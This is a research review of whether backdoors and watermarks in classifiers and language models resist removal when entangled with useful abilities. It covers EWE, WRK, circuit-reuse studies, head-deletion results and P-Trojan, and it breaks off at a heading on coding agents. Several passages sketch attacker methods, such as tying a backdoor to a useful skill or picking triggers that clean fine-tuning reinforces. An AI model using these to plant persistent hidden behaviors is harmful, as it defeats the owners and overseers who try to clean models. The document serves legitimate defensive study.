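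An unlearning method that works on one kind of target can fail on another. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to remove toxic language with an objective they had designed for dangerous knowledge, and toxicity fell by only 2% to 3%. They then found a direction for toxicity in each of nine layers and trained the model to stop using any of them, which reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%. The direction changes a lot from layer to layer, so an edit to one layer misses most of it. A behavior can therefore be hard to remove because it is spread across layers, even if it is not closely tied to anything useful.

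Some general tendencies depend on a small number of weights. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced this wider misbehavior, although the model still learned to give the bad medical advice. Sondej and Yang's doubts may therefore apply more to their method than to tendencies in general.

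### From separating abilities to merging them

Selective gradient masking shows that a trainer can control how separate two abilities will be. An attacker might be able to use the same controls to tie a harmful behavior to a useful skill. For example, the attacker could restrict training on both to the same small group of weights, and never train the network to perform the skill without those weights. A defender who damaged the weights to remove the harmful behavior would then damage the skill too.

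The experiments make it plausible that harmful behaviors could resist removal if they were entangled with useful capabilities, but they did not test this. None of Wybitul and colleagues' models was more entangled than the one with ordinary training. There may be a little or a lot of room for entanglement beyond what ordinary training produces.

An attacker would also have to defeat every removal method the defender might use, since the defender can choose the least damaging one. RMU did so little damage to the ordinary model that even if an attacker made that damage several times larger, the defender would have little reason to stop. Forgetting of this kind is often reversible, but that may not matter to a defender who only needs the behavior to stay off in normal use.

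Even when a harmful behavior and a useful capability share weights, removing the behavior may not damage the capability much, as the two-input network also illustrates. Later training could also loosen the connection. In OLMo, harmful answers became much easier to separate during a stage of training meant only to improve the model's answers. An attacker who merges two abilities would need them to stay merged through any training the model's next owner does.

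## Watermarks deliberately tied to a model's main task

Owners of AI models have a legitimate reason to plant behaviors that are hard to remove, because a watermark is useful only if a thief cannot easily get rid of it. Like a company with a backdoored model, the thief wants to remove the planted behavior and keep the useful abilities. Some watermark designers have deliberately entangled the two, so their experiments directly test whether entanglement makes removal harder.

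### Why plain watermarks vanish from copies

A thief can steal a model without seeing its weights. Many companies let customers send inputs to a model over the internet and receive its answers. In model extraction, a thief collects many of these answers and trains a new network to reproduce them.

The thief normally sends the model ordinary inputs, so the answers contain little information about how it reacts to the trigger. The copy of the two-input network therefore lost the planted answer, even though that answer shared a neuron with the useful task. Jia and colleagues found that ordinary training also tends to separate a watermark from the main task. They trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits, and to give a planted answer when a small white square appeared in the corner. The watermarked digits activated fewer neurons than normal digits, and different ones.

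A thief who has the weights can easily remove a plain watermark. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much an image classifier's weights must change, relative to their overall size, to remove its watermark. Fine-tuning on clean images changed them by 14%, which mostly disabled the watermark while accuracy stayed high. A change of 3% in the direction most damaging to the watermark brought its success rate close to zero.

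### How an entangled watermark is trained

Jia and colleagues' method, Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), makes a network represent watermarked inputs and normal inputs in the same way. For a network that reads digits, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as 3s and 5s.
2. Add the trigger to some images of 3s and label them as 5s. The position of the trigger matters, so the method calculates where it would most affect how well the two groups mix.
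3. Train the network on a few batches of normal data, then on one batch that combines the triggered 3s with real 5s. Repeat until training is finished.

On the combined batches, the training program minimizes

classification error − κ × (sum of the soft nearest neighbor losses in all layers)

The soft nearest neighbor loss is high when two groups of activations are mixed, so subtracting it from the training loss rewards the network for processing triggered 3s like real 5s. The weight κ sets the size of the reward.

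After this training, mostly the same neurons respond to both groups. A thief's copy has to learn to recognize real 5s, and Jia and colleagues expect it to learn the response to triggered 3s in the process. Xiao and colleagues make the related argument that a copy will not inherit a watermark whose representation is perpendicular to that of the thief's queries in any layer. In a purely linear network, this follows because the answers to a set of queries determine the weights only along the directions those queries span.

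At moderate values of κ, the watermark worked in about 40% of cases and the model was about as accurate as one without a watermark. At higher values, the watermark's success rate approached 100%, but the model's accuracy fell substantially. The watermark was more robust on pictures of clothing when the source and target classes looked alike, but there was no clear trend on spoken words.

### How much of the behavior reaches the copy

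Jia and colleagues compared EWE with a plain watermark on five datasets. The thief knew the network's design and had its training inputs, but had to get the labels from the watermarked model. The table shows how often the thief's copies gave the planted answer, minus how often a model without a watermark gave it. The last column compares the original models.

| Task | Plain watermark in the copy | EWE in the copy | Accuracy lost by using EWE instead of a plain watermark |
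|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 66% | 0.1 points |
| Clothing | 9% | 58% | 0.2 points |
| Spoken words | 4% | 42% | 0.6 points |
| Clothing, with a deeper network | 6% | 25% | 3.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 8% | 19% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 8% | 22% | 0.3 points |
| Average | 6% | 38% | 0.81 points |

Results differed greatly between easy and hard tasks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, the planted answer was unreliable even in the original model, where it appeared only 26% more often than by chance. Jia and colleagues partly blame the design of the deeper networks, which are ResNets and have residual connections that add the input of a group of layers directly to its output. Triggered images share few features with the target class, and entangling the two in such a network can make it misclassify normal images.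 Having more classes also made entanglement harder.

Later researchers found that EWE's watermark passed into copies at much higher rates on CIFAR-10. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, found that it worked 65% to 69% of the time in copies with three of the triggers they tried. Xiao and colleagues measured over 99%, although models without the watermark also gave the planted answer 17.5% of the time. The experiments used different triggers and training settings, so a single figure would be misleading. All three studies found that a planted behavior can pass into a copy even if the copy's maker never sees the trigger. A planted behavior could therefore also survive when a company tries to clean a model by distillation.

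Other methods can achieve this without deliberate entanglement. Ngo and colleagues also tested a method by Gan and colleagues, which trains a watermark to survive the most damaging small change to the weights. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the copy gave the planted answer to 96.5% of trigger images unrelated to the model's task. That test did not include EWE, so it does not show which method is better.

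### Pruning, fine-tuning and guessing

An owner can identify a stolen model even if the watermark works only some of the time. If a model without the watermark would give the planted answer in at most 10% of cases, the owner needs about 30 queries to show theft with 95% confidence when the watermark's success rate is 23%, and just under 100 when it is 19%. Jia and colleagues therefore asked whether a thief could push the success rate below about 20%.

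Pruning the least active neurons of a copied model removed the watermark only after accuracy had fallen by more than 40 percentage points. This fits Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which backdoors on highly active neurons also survived this kind of pruning.

Fine-pruning worked better for the thief but still left the watermark with a success rate of around 20% by the time accuracy began to suffer. The test favored the watermark because the thief fine-tuned on data labeled by the watermarked model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such labels contain information about the watermark even when the images are normal. A company that cleans its own model can use correct labels from another source, so the result is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning would work for it.

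EWE also evaded Neural Cleanse, a well-known method of searching for triggers. Neural Cleanse checks whether unusually small changes can make a model assign images from every other class to one particular class, and flags the model if its anomaly score is above 2. Models with the plain watermark scored 8.84 on average, while those with EWE scored 1.24. Jia and colleagues explain that EWE links only one pair of classes, so it leaves the distances between the others almost unchanged.

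A thief who knows how EWE works can try to reverse it by training the copy to keep the two groups apart. Jia and colleagues assumed this thief knew every detail of the watermark, including the trigger, except which two classes it linked.

| Task | Success in an ordinary copy | After a wrong guess | After the right guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 41.6% | 30.1% | 0.08% |
| Clothing | 48.8% | 22.8% | 6.3% |

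With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that training a copy for each would defeat the purpose of stealing the model. But a thief who knew the trigger could probably add it to images from each class and find the pair from the model's answers, without training any copies. The watermark's protection seems to depend mainly on keeping the trigger secret, because entanglement did not make the behavior hard to remove once the thief knew what to separate.

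### Independent estimates of the removal cost

The survey *SoK* (2021) tested 11 watermarks, including EWE, against a wide range of removal methods, and none survived every method. It counted a watermark as removed if the owner could no longer verify it and the model had lost at most five points of accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the best removal method for each watermark lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, removing EWE lowered accuracy by three points, compared with at most two for the others, so entanglement added only about one point to the loss. EWE was also the only watermark on ImageNet that survived every method of modifying the stolen model's weights.

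EWE watermarks survived when the thief trained a copy from random weights, but not when the copy started from a network pretrained on other images. Such a network already has useful visual features, so it may learn the task without learning the features that carry the watermark. On ImageNet, copying a model this way took about a quarter of the time needed to train one from scratch, but it required at least 500,000 images.

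Entanglement gave no clear advantage against plain fine-tuning. Ngo and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers watermarked with five methods, and no method was consistently better than the rest across triggers and training settings. This fits the earlier point that fine-tuning can change busy neurons. EWE also had the lowest accuracy on normal images.

Fine-tuning often left the watermarks dormant. When Ngo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned models on the original clean data, several watermarks returned, in some cases completely, although this data contained no triggers. They argue that fine-tuning had not moved the weights far enough from their old values, so training on the original data moved them back. Retraining did not strengthen watermarks in extracted copies, which had learned their weights separately.

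### Removing a watermark without knowing the trigger

A classifier's decision boundaries separate the inputs that get one label from those that get another. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, argue that watermarks such as EWE resist removal mainly because they distort these boundaries, which creates errors around the watermarked images. The distortion also makes it easier to fool the model with small, deliberate changes to an image. Tests on normal images don't measure this weakness, so if Zhu and colleagues are right, the 0.81-point loss in Jia and colleagues' results understates how much the watermark harms the model.

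A thief can also attack the distorted boundaries. In November 2025, Xiao and colleagues presented WRK, a removal method that relies on how these watermarks are commonly made. The owner changes a normal image and gives it a different label, so there must be a boundary somewhere between the two images. A thief who disturbs the boundaries around normal images is likely to disturb this one too, even without knowing what the trigger looks like.

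WRK needs the model's weights and a small set of normal images. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this was 5% of the training data. It works as follows:

1. Take some of the images and add strong noise to each, calculated to push the model toward a wrong answer.
2. Give each noisy image a random label.
3. Reset the last layer of the network.
4. Fine-tune the network on the normal and noisy images together, with a penalty that keeps the last layer from returning to its old weights.

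The normal images preserve the useful task, while the random labels break up the regions around those images. Adversarial training, a common defense, also uses noisy images, but it keeps the noise small and the labels correct, so it moves the boundaries much less.

WRK, the method mentioned earlier, reduced EWE's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8.75% and lowered accuracy by only 0.54 points. Xiao and colleagues measured a higher success rate, 17.5%, in models without the watermark, so by this test WRK removed the watermark completely.

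Xiao and colleagues state that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled watermarks, but their results do not fully support this. The table shows how often the EWE watermark still worked after several removal methods, with accuracy in parentheses. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, while FST fine-tunes the model and pushes its last layer away from the old weights. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

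| Method | Original model, CIFAR-10 | Extracted copy, CIFAR-10 | Original model, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% (92.0%) | 99.7% (89.2%) | 99.9% (86.4%) |
| Fine-pruning | 99.9% (89.9%) | 81.7% (87.8%) | 98.7% (84.5%) |
| BTI-DBF | 12.7% (90.2%) | 10.2% (87.1%) | 92.6% (85.9%) |
| FST | 23.6% (90.0%) | 5.3% (87.3%) | 69.1% (84.0%) |
| WRK | 8.8% (91.4%) | 5.9% (88.5%) | 10.6% (84.4%) |

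On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF had already brought EWE down to about 13%, which is also below the rate in models without the watermark. In the extracted copy, FST did slightly better than WRK. WRK's main advantage on CIFAR-10 is preserving more accuracy. The claim that older methods fail is much more accurate for Imagenette, where only WRK worked.

WRK's results also depend on its settings. When Xiao and colleagues made the noise a third as strong, EWE still worked between 31% and 91% of the time. Stronger noise reduced this to 4% or less, but accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.8 points. A thief who does not know the trigger can't measure the watermark's success rate, and may have to add extra noise to be safe. Removing the watermark in practice therefore probably lowers accuracy by more than 0.54 points.

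### Watermarks without a trigger pattern

Xiao and colleagues then designed the class-feature watermark, which avoids the weakness WRK exploits. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the owner takes 150 images from ten unrelated classes, gives them all the same label, and adds them to the training data. The owner adds no pattern to normal images, so there is no boundary between normal images and watermarked versions of them for WRK to break.

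The owner then fine-tunes the model with two additional goals. One is to make the average activations for watermarked and normal images more similar, which should help the watermark pass into copies. The other is to keep the watermarked images close to one another when later training changes the network.

Xiao and colleagues also trained versions with only some of these goals. Comparing these versions tests entanglement better than comparing different watermarks, because the planted images stay the same.

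| Training | Entanglement score | Accuracy of the original | Watermark success in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal | 0.19 | 93.7% | 57% |
| Similar activations only | 0.92 | 93.3% | 92% |
| Watermarked images kept together only | 0.04 | 93.4% | 69% |
| Both goals | 0.75 | 93.3% | 91% |

Rewarding similar activations raised the watermark's success in the copy by 35 points and lowered the original model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. But the watermark still transferred to the copy fairly well when the entanglement score was 0.04. For ordinary backdoors, Xiao and colleagues found that success in copies dropped sharply when the score was below 0.3. They suggest that the watermark transferred despite its low score because the planted inputs are real images.

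The paper reports that class-feature watermarks kept a success rate of at least 70.15% in copies after WRK. It tested two extraction methods on each of five tasks, including text and speech classification. One of the ten results in its table is below the reported minimum, at 64.7%, and the others range from 70.7% to 88.7%. EWE scored only 22% on the same measure.

After removal, many of the watermarked images move together from the planted label to another one. Xiao and colleagues add the share with this new label to the share that still has the planted one, and call this measure label clustering. It is a reasonable way to prove ownership, since a model without the watermark would spread these images across many labels. But a harmful backdoor has to produce a particular action, so a trigger that reliably produces a different one does not serve the attacker's purpose.

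In one test on an original model, WRK reduced the rate of planted answers from 100% to 19.6%, but the activations for the watermarked images still formed a clear cluster. The owner could still have used that cluster to prove ownership, whereas a backdoor weakened to the same degree would have failed about four times out of five.

For that test, Xiao and colleagues chose a version because its answers and clustering were only weakly linked. The planted answers survived better in their main tests. After WRK, they still appeared 92% to 95% of the time in the original models and 56% to 73% of the time in copies, so the models would still be dangerous if those answers were harmful.

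The role of entanglement in this resistance is less clear. Xiao and colleagues say the watermark withstands WRK mainly because of the missing boundary and the tight clustering, and that entanglement helps it survive copying, pruning and fine-tuning. They also designed the watermark with WRK in mind, but none of the removal methods they tried was designed for class-feature watermarks. EWE looked much stronger before researchers developed removal methods suited to it.

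### From watermarks to harmful backdoors

*SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make watermarks harder to remove by making them respond to a narrower range of triggers. Many removal methods don't need the exact trigger, because they can find an approximate one that also produces the planted answer and train the model to ignore it. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the model to answer correctly when the trigger is only approximate, so that only a very close match produces the planted answer. They report that the watermark withstood six removal methods.

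A harmful backdoor could use the same technique to resist removal without being entangled with anything useful. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether their watermark passes into extracted copies, because they focused on models with public weights. *T2S* (2026) describes a watermark designed to survive extraction followed by pruning, reduced weight precision, or a second extraction.

The watermark results are hard to apply to backdoors in language models. Almost all of these experiments used fairly small classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. EWE ties the planted behavior to a single target class, and a model that writes text or code has no obvious equivalent. EWE also did worse on harder tasks and in networks with residual connections, which language models also have. It requires control of training, which an attacker who only leaves poisoned documents on the web does not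 have. None of these experiments tested whether a trigger can be entangled with an ability as broad as programming in a large language model.

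## Backdoors that reuse a language model's own circuits and tokens

Watermark designers had to use special training to tie a planted behavior to a classifier's main task. In a language model, some of that connection may form without such training when a backdoor uses an ability the model already has.

### Borrowing a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together do one job. A backdoor with its own circuit has parts that detect the trigger and parts that produce the planted behavior, all used only for the backdoor. A backdoor that reuses a circuit needs new parts only to detect the trigger and switch on the existing circuit.

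*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether backdoors reuse language circuits in Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during initial training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights.

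The researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads involved. They gave the model an English text followed by a fake Latin phrase, then replaced one head's output with its average output on texts containing the real trigger. If this made the first token of a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They repeated this for every head and listed the ten with the largest effects. They then made a similar list for ordinary language by comparing French or German texts with English ones, all without triggers.

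The Jaccard index measures how much two such lists overlap. It is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten that share x heads contain 20 − x distinct heads in total, so J = x / (20 − x). Lasnier and colleagues found J values from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8-billion-weight model, the French lists shared five heads and the German lists shared six. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about a tenth of a head on average.

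This is far more overlap than chance would produce, but four to seven of the ten trigger heads are not on the language list. Some of those may be language heads that just missed the cutoff, and others may be used only for the trigger. The index also does not account for how much each head contributes, so it does not show how much the backdoor depends on the shared heads.

The shared heads seem to be part of the models' normal language ability. Many of them also matter for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers. For the head with the strongest overlap in each model, the researchers also compared its average output after the trigger with its output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

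### The route from trigger to French

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. Attention heads in the early layers combine information from the phrase's nine tokens at the last token. Many heads share this work, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the last layer's MLP (the neurons each layer has besides its attention heads), which turns it into French words. This MLP accounts for about 63% of the effect and handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

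In many of the middle layers, simple classifiers that could recognize ordinary French from a layer's activations labeled the triggered text as English. Yet disrupting the activations at the trigger's last token in any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues describe the trigger's signal as perpendicular to the model's direction for French. They also report that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden, so their description is less certain than the conclusion that a defense that checks those layers for signs of French would miss the backdoor.

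If the trigger's signal is separate from ordinary French in the middle of the network, a defender may be able to remove it there. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried this by using sparse autoencoders to switch off the dictionary entries most associated with the trigger. At layer 15 of the same model's 32 layers, this reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%, and the share it continued in German from 92% to zero. The same kind of edit at the last layer did not reduce the French share.

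The edit at layer 15 worked best when about 1% of the autoencoder's training examples contained triggers. At about 0.02%, the proportion in the model's normal training mix, the largest drops at that layer were 38 points for French and 5 for German. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't add examples of it. Finding a trigger's features is also not enough to remove the backdoor. One autoencoder had an entry that identified triggered prompts perfectly, but switching off its trigger-related entries didn't change the model's output.

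### A few heads or many layers

Researchers disagree about which parts of a language model hold a backdoor. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) studied small GPT-2 models that produced toxic text after a trigger. They concluded that the most important parts are the early-layer MLPs and the trigger's embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer. In toy models with three layers, replacing any one MLP's output with its average removed the backdoor behavior.

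However, when Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLPs during the poisoned training, a toy model still learned a weaker backdoor in its other parts, although this took 50% more training. An attacker who controls training may therefore have some choice about where a backdoor forms.

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace backdoors to a small set of attention heads. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. They planted three backdoors in each model: one made it misclassify news stories, one made it refuse every request, and one made it answer harmful requests. To score a head, they took its average output on triggered prompts, inserted it while the model processed a clean prompt, and measured how much more likely the planted answer became. They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. The table gives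 the attack success rates.

| Model | Planted behavior | No heads deleted | 16 heads deleted | 32 heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Wrong news category | 100% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama | Refusal | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama | Harmful answers | 76% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen | Wrong news category | 92% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen | Refusal | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen | Harmful answers | 79% | 67% | 54% |

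The paper says that deleting about 3% of the heads, roughly 32, is enough to reduce attack success by over 90%, but this is true of only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama. The high-scoring heads do matter, though. When the researchers added, rather than subtracted, the backdoor vector built from these heads at a single layer, the planted behavior appeared on 27% to 100% of clean prompts, up from none.

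Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, reach a different conclusion. They also used Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they undid the weight changes from poisoned training instead of deleting whole components. The backdoor still worked after they undid every change to the attention weights, but undoing every change to the MLPs eliminated it. Eliminating it required undoing the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers out of 32, but four to six were enough if they also undid the attention changes in those layers.

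The backdoor survived when Li and Kim shuffled the MLP changes between layers. They conclude that many layers redundantly store the link between trigger and behavior, and that any one of these layers can activate the backdoor. The claim about single layers seems too strong, because the backdoor failed when 20 altered MLPs were still in place. The paper also describes the backdoor as deeply entangled, but these experiments demonstrate redundancy and do not test whether the altered neurons do anything useful.

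The disagreement probably does not come from the type of trigger or the training method. Both studies planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, and both included one that makes the model refuse requests after the phrase "Current year: 2024". Deleting heads still worked badly on that backdoor.

The difference between the interventions is a better explanation. Deleting a head removes everything it does, including what it did before the poisoning, whereas undoing the changes made by poisoned training restores the head's original function. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens, so some heads must carry information about the trigger to the place where the answer begins. If the original heads can already do this, poisoned training doesn't have to change them. Undoing the attention changes would then leave the backdoor intact, while deleting the heads would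 break it. On this account, heads carry the trigger's signal and MLPs link it to the behavior, which is also roughly what happens in Gaperon. Neither study applied both interventions to the same poisoned model, so this remains a conjecture.

The effect of disabling a head may depend on how it is done. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, zeroing the single highest-scoring head never lowered attack success by more than 15 points. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) instead made a single head in a critical layer spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens, which reduced attack success by 38% to 60%. Which components need editing also depends on the model. Li and Kim could clean Llama models by editing MLPs alone, but on Mistral-7B they also had to edit attention heads. In one test, attack success was still 53% when they included two heads, but fell to 8% with eight.

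### Rare triggers and common ones

A defender who knows the trigger may be able to block it without changing the circuit. If the trigger is a very rare token, the defender can delete it from every prompt or give it the embedding of a harmless token, with little effect on normal use. One such trigger is "cf", which received most of the weight when *MetaBackdoor* (2026) estimated how much each token contributed to a backdoored model's answer.

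Blocking a phrase is less reliable, even when the phrase is rare. The three words of Gaperon's French trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, so a filter for the exact phrase would miss most of the working versions. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, which replicates the refusal backdoor from *Backdoor Attribution*, notes that prompts similar in meaning to "Current year: 2024" also activated the backdoor.

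*Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* found that both rare and frequent tokens worked as triggers in multilingual models that classify text as toxic or harmless. A defender can't make a model ignore an everyday word, a whole topic or a common sentence structure without harming normal use. The main backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* activates when the input exceeds a certain length, so it needs no trigger word. A model needs information about the positions of its tokens, so a defender can't simply remove it.

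But a backdoor triggered by an everyday word will often activate by accident, and users will notice. An attacker can avoid this by combining common words into a rare phrase, such as "albert and james", which Lamparth and Reuel used in their larger model. Because the phrase is rare, no useful ability depends on the link between the whole phrase and the planted behavior, and that link is all the defender needs to break.

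Such a link may be separable even when the trigger is a single common word. The trigger in the toy models was "love", which they had first learned as one of many positive words. After poisoning, the activations for inputs containing "love" formed a separate cluster from those for inputs with other positive words. This suggests that a defender could target the trigger without affecting other positive words, although the models might still handle "love" less well in normal use.

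Li and Kim tested a method for removing backdoors with either kind of trigger, without knowing what the trigger is. They planted six new backdoors in separate copies of the suspect model and looked for neurons that changed strongly and consistently each time. They then reset those neurons in the original model and fine-tuned it on about 200 clean examples. The method relies on different backdoors using some of the same neurons, which might also explain why unlearning one backdoor can weaken others. The table gives attack success rates for backdoors that make the model refuse requests.

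| Llama-2 model | Trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Reset and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | "BadMagic" | 98.9% | 100% | 7.5% |
| 7B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 74.0% | 76.3% | 5.6% |
| 7B | "Current year: 2024" | 63.3% | 68.5% | 8.4% |
| 13B | "BadMagic" | 100% | 98.5% | 30.2% |
| 13B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 74.9% | 75.6% | 24.3% |
| 13B | "Current year: 2024" | 83.1% | 81.3% | 26.6% |

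The trigger phrases made of ordinary words were about as easy to remove as the invented word "BadMagic". The comparison is imperfect because "BadMagic" appeared at random positions, while the phrases came at the start of the prompt. More importantly, the paper reports utility only for models with the "BadMagic" trigger. It does not test whether a cleaned model still answers ordinary questions about OpenAI. Removing the backdoor would make those answers worse if the trigger were entangled with the topic.

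### The cost of cutting shared parts

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the heads shared by trigger and language were important to both by deleting them and comparing the rise in perplexity with that from deleting random heads. For German, perplexity rose both after the trigger and in ordinary German text, by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than with random heads. For French, it hardly changed in either case in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models have redundant circuits for French because they trained on so much of it.

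Overlap therefore came with a trade-off in German, but in French the deletion seems to have damaged neither the model's language ability nor the backdoor. However, perplexity measures the backdoor only indirectly. Most words in a French continuation follow other French words, so the model can predict them well even if the trigger no longer works.

The replication of *Backdoor Attribution* measured the damage more directly, by grading the models' answers to normal prompts. Qwen's answers began to get worse after two heads were deleted, before the deletions had much effect on the backdoor. Deleting 32 heads from Llama lowered the exact-match attack success rate to 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests, often in slightly different words, and it did worse on normal prompts. Both models also began refusing some harmless requests that contained no trigger. *Why attack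 success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* concludes that no number of deleted heads weakened the backdoor without also harming the model's normal behavior.

This looks like entanglement, but the replication did not test whether deleting 32 random heads would have done as much harm. It also covered only one planted behavior, on two fairly small models.

More selective edits can avoid most of the damage. Li and Kim took a 7-billion-weight Llama model that insulted users when it encountered "BadMagic", reset 3% of its MLP neurons, and then fine-tuned it. Attack success fell from 59.3% to 2.5%, while the model's average score on ten benchmarks rose from 56.3 to 57.8. Fine-tuning alone raised the average to 58.3 without weakening the backdoor, so resetting the neurons lowered the average by only about half a point. Antoun and colleagues also stopped the language switch with a selective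 edit, but they did not measure how well the edited models still wrote ordinary French or German.

When a backdoor reuses a model's circuits, deleting whole attention heads can plausibly damage useful abilities, but nobody has shown that reuse increases the damage from the best available removal method. These researchers were studying or removing backdoors, and none tried to maximize the overlap with useful abilities. To test the effect directly, researchers could plant the same behavior in two copies of a model, training one to reuse the model's circuits and the other to avoid them. They could then apply several removal methods to both and compare the utility lost at the same attack success rate.

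## Backdoors that survive further training

Many companies train a downloaded model further for their own work without ever searching it for backdoors. This training sometimes removes a backdoor by accident and sometimes leaves it fully working, depending partly on how the backdoor's gradient relates to the gradient of the useful task.

### What a clean training step does to a backdoor

A backdoor has a loss of its own, which is low when the model is likely to produce the planted behavior after the trigger. Let B be the gradient of that loss, and C the gradient of the loss on the owner's clean data. A training step moves the weights by −ηC, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, start from the usual approximation for small steps:

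new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (B · C)

Suppose a model has two weights and is trained with a learning rate of 0.01. Normal inputs do not use the first weight, so let C be (0, 2). The table shows what one clean step does to three possible backdoors.

| Backdoor gradient B | B · C | Change in backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | None | Persists |
| (3, −1) | −2 | Rises by 0.02 | Weakens |
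| (3, 1) | 2 | Falls by 0.02 | Gets stronger |

The backdoor with gradient (3, 0) depends only on a weight that clean data never changes, so it persists without being entangled with anything, like the early backdoors in dormant neurons. The backdoor with gradient (3, 1) is entangled with the useful task through the learning signal. Its gradient is partly aligned with the task's, so every step that improves the task also reinforces the backdoor.

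Alignment can also make removing a backdoor harm clean performance. A defender who knows the backdoor might train directly against it by moving the weights along its gradient, B. With B at (3, 1), one step raises the backdoor's loss by 0.10 but also raises the clean loss by 0.02. The defender can instead change only the first weight, which raises the backdoor's loss by 0.09 without changing the clean loss. Such a direction exists unless the backdoor and clean gradients lie on the same line. Alignment therefore protects a backdoor much better from an owner who doesn't know about it than from one who does.

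### Choosing a trigger that clean training reinforces

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, built an attack called P-Trojan on this principle. It searches for a trigger that makes the backdoor's gradient point in a similar direction to the useful task's gradient. They tested it on three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to refuse when the trigger was present.

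In the smallest model, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.20 for an ordinary backdoor and 0.60 for P-Trojan. Training on clean reviews lowered the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%. The comparison supports the principle only loosely, because a cosine of 0.20 is still positive, so by the formula clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor slightly. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the output of the last layer, which may not match the gradients of all the weights. The gradients also change during training.

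In these experiments, the owner trained the model twice, first on clean reviews and then on programming and math problems mixed with some of the reviews. P-Trojan still worked 99% to 100% of the time after both rounds. Cui and colleagues say that common backdoors lose 50% to 70% of their effect after several rounds of fine-tuning, but their own results vary more widely. A backdoor with a fixed trigger of rare tokens vanished from one model and kept about 2% of its original success in another. A backdoor whose trigger was chosen only to make the planted answer likely kept 15% to 29%.

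Backdoors that the attacker had written directly into the weights initially worked on only 49% to 69% of triggered inputs, but they kept 74% to 100% of that success. They were made without gradient alignment, so a backdoor can evidently survive these two rounds of training without it.

P-Trojan's survival also depended on what the owner trained the model on afterward. The table shows the 1.5-billion-weight model after the second round, which was run in three ways.

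| Second round of training | Attack success | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and math only | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| Programming, math and some old reviews | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Part of the network frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

An owner who took care to preserve the old task also preserved the backdoor. Alignment predicts this, but it is not strong evidence that the task and the backdoor are linked. When the data contained no reviews, the model may simply have forgotten both because it had learned both from reviews.

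The attack may also make the model worse at math. After both rounds, the 1.5-billion-weight model solved 41% of the math problems, compared with 59% for a model that had never had a backdoor. Neither round was meant to train against the trigger, so the experiments do not show how much ability the model would lose if a defender removed P-Trojan on purpose.

### Coding agents trained with rewards

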